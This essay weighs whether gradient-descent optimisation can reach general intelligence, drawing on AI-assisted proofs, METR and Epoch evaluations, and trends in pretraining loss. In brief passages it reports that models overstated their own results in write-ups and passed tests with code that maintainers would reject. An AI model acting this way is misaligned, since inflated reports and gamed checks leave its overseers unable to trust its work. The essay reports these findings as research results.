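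The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody has a version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

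Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a and b and the bottom row is c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, the permanent is still the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for a grid of the numbers 1 to 9 and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid fairly quickly by adding and multiplying. The proofs show that it cannot do the same for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

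In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a less famous result from the same day. Researchers had sought for decades a faster way to find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, and Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to check the argument and then simplify and clarify it.

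No training set contained these proofs, because nobody had them. So a language model can contribute ideas that experts had missed, even though it can compute only a fixed set of functions, as Thomas objects. Thomas could reply that intelligence means creating explanations, and that 17 million unreadable lines establish the Riemann hypothesis without explaining why it is true. This reply is weaker for VP ≠ VNP, because a day after the proofs came out, Aaronson could already outline how they seem to work, with a difficult compression step followed by one of the oldest techniques in the subject.

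### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

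A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for that long. Passing an automatic check is also easier than doing the job well. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software in one popular coding benchmark would have rejected about half of the changes that passed its tests. That was in March 2026, with earlier models, but later models could still pass tests with code that maintainers would reject.

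### Work without an answer key

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. It graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

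These tasks come from one employer, but METR found something similar. Its staff had models design new evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An Epoch experiment from October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, bears more directly on optimisation. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. The models' write-ups made these results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so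 they weren't really inventing it.

The models fell far short on this test, even though it was scored automatically and they could run experiments and measure the results. So a lack of checkable answers can't explain every failure. Choosing which experiment to run next takes judgement, even when a computer can score the final result.

### The pretraining loss

Pretraining minimises a model's loss, so a record of that loss bears directly on optimisation. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code held out from training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

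The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log P over all tokens in the text. The first two columns below use figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third converts each log-perplexity into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
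| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These small differences compound with each token. Lowering the log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times as probable.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and would take about a year at the later one. Standard scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to data and computing power, would instead suggest a slowdown.

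The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of ordinary improvements, applied together with computing power accumulated in the meantime, would produce the same sharp bend. If so, the faster rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend might also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4.

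### How much the loss explains

Better prediction does not explain all the gains in ability between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clearer comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

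In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend at all on the later reinforcement learning. This counts against treating one loss as a measure of intelligence, but not against optimisation as a training method, because reinforcement learning is also optimisation.

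A faster fall in loss also need not bring faster gains in measured capability. When the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026, two broad indexes of capability kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesised in December that the difference arises because some models make better use of extra output tokens than others. Log-perplexity would not capture this, because it measures one prediction at a time, while a model may write thousands of tokens before it solves a problem.

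The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So although we can extend the loss curve to estimate how well a future model will predict code, we can't use it to predict when, or whether, the model will become good at choosing research questions.

### How much credit goes to gradient descent

A success refutes the claim that systems trained this way could never do the task. It is much weaker evidence that gradient descent is the best route to general intelligence, or that gradient descent alone produced the success. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician chose the setting, and Lean checked the steps by fixed rules that no network had to learn. Other systems add search, a computer for running code, or dozens of copies of the model working together. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3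 also changed a great deal with the software around the model.

On the other hand, mathematicians had proof checkers for decades without getting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The trained network supplied something the checker couldn't, and the checker let people trust the result. People who think optimisation has to be combined with something else can cite this as an example, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that optimisation could never work, because very little would be left without the trained network.

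Better data also account for some of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the best public training recipes and text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, while better recipes, including better optimisers, made it 3.7 times as efficient. The proportions may differ for large models. Still, much of the improvement came from people collecting and filtering text, and another method of learning could benefit from the same text.

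Gradient-trained networks have also had far more money, computing power and researchers than other methods, which makes the comparison uneven. The alternatives might do better with similar resources, but they might have received less because they did worse in early tests. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without running a large alternative system, and few people will pay for one before it has worked on a smaller scale.

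The same caution applies to the failures. Epoch's October experiment tested only two models with one budget. Because horizons double every few months, today's failures are weak evidence about what gradient descent can ever produce.

### Missing objectives

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues find that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But progress on open-ended tasks is slower, and critics and defenders of optimisation can each offer a reason.

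The defenders' reason is that reinforcement learning needs something to reward. A program can check a proof or run a unit test in seconds, but judging whether a research direction was good may take years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support. Progress on several measures sped up around the time developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily, but an index based on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such settings, which may be why progress on the index didn't speed up. But developers also let models reason at greater length in the same months, so the timing alone can't establish the cause.

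Suppose a professor has to choose between two thesis topics for a student. In five years she will know whether the chosen topic led anywhere, but she will never know what would have come of the other. No program can score her choice today. But this would be just as much of a problem for AlphaEvolve, which needs an evaluator, or for a system like AlexNot, which needs examples to check its programs against. If this is the main difficulty, a usable objective is missing, and replacing gradient descent with another way of pursuing an objective wouldn't help.

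Critics such as Stanley and Lehman can reply that some things will never have such an objective. How interesting a topic is depends partly on what people have already discovered, so a fixed score for interest would be out of date after the next discovery. The lack of an objective would then be a limit of optimisation itself, or at least of optimisation towards a fixed target. A score that people keep revising might avoid the problem, but then the people revising it would be supplying much of the intelligence.

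Developers could try using a trained model as the judge. Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for this approach because an optimiser would exploit the judge's errors. But people also learn judgement without being given correct answers, by reading good work and hearing what others think of it. Pretraining data includes some of the same material, since it contains book reviews and referees' comments as well as proofs.

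An experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Developers could train a model on experts' choices of research questions in some fields, then have new experts judge its choices in others. If the new experts' ratings kept rising with more training, the gap would seem to come from a shortage of objectives, which money and time could fix. If the trained judge's scores rose but the new experts' ratings did not, the critics would have a much stronger case.

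### Surveys and forecasts

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People often cite this result as evidence that researchers doubt the current approach, but most of the 475 respondents were academics, so they may not represent researchers at the companies that build the largest models.

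The question was also about scaling, not optimisation. Someone who wants to replace the transformer with another network trained by gradient descent could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who agrees with Jaeger that only a self-producing organism can have goals. Only the second thinks optimisation is the wrong foundation. The meaning of "current approaches" has since shifted, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems was fairly new when the respondents answered and is now a large part of how developers train their best models.

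Expert doubts about AI have also had a poor record recently. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, were furthest off, along with the general public. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

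This is a good reason to discount confident predictions that AI is about to stall. It is weaker evidence on whether AGI needs a new foundation, because benchmark scores and revenue can be counted by a fixed date. A forecaster could have badly underestimated scores on FrontierMath and still be right that models will have trouble choosing their own problems.

### Doubts about transformers and doubts about optimisation

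Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and later co-founded Sakana AI, said in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He recalled that before 2017 researchers kept making small improvements to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, until the transformer suddenly made most of that work irrelevant. He thinks the field may be making the same mistake with transformers.

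The precedent is a good argument for trying other architectures. But an architecture is an arrangement of calculations, and gradient descent is a way of setting the weights in it. Researchers kept using gradient descent when they moved from recurrent networks to transformers, and after another change like that one they would still use optimisation. Sakana AI's Frontier Intelligence Group, which works on alternatives, goes further by looking for replacements for backpropagation, although its version of predictive coding still minimises a loss.

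Łukasz Kaiser, another author of the 2017 paper, joined OpenAI, and in a May 2026 debate he defended the transformer. He had argued in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason were already a new paradigm, still at an early stage. If that is right, at least one big change has come from a new objective without a new architecture.

Jerry Tworek worked on reasoning models at OpenAI before leaving in January 2026 to found Core Automation. He wants models that keep learning from experience after release, instead of having their weights frozen, and that need far less training data. A new kind of gradient training might achieve both. Sutton's Oak Lab and LeCun's company also use gradient training but change when a network learns or what it predicts.

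David Silver, first author of *Reward is enough*, also left a large laboratory in early 2026. He founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human text. He therefore rejects much of how today's language models are made, but is betting more heavily on optimisation than their developers are.

The leading laboratories plan to keep optimising, but not all of them expect current methods to be enough. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. Pachocki thinks there could be a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, and Lorica reports that he expects AI to contribute to them. If he is right, models trained by gradient descent might help to discover its replacement, though they would have to do much better than they did in Epoch's October experiment.
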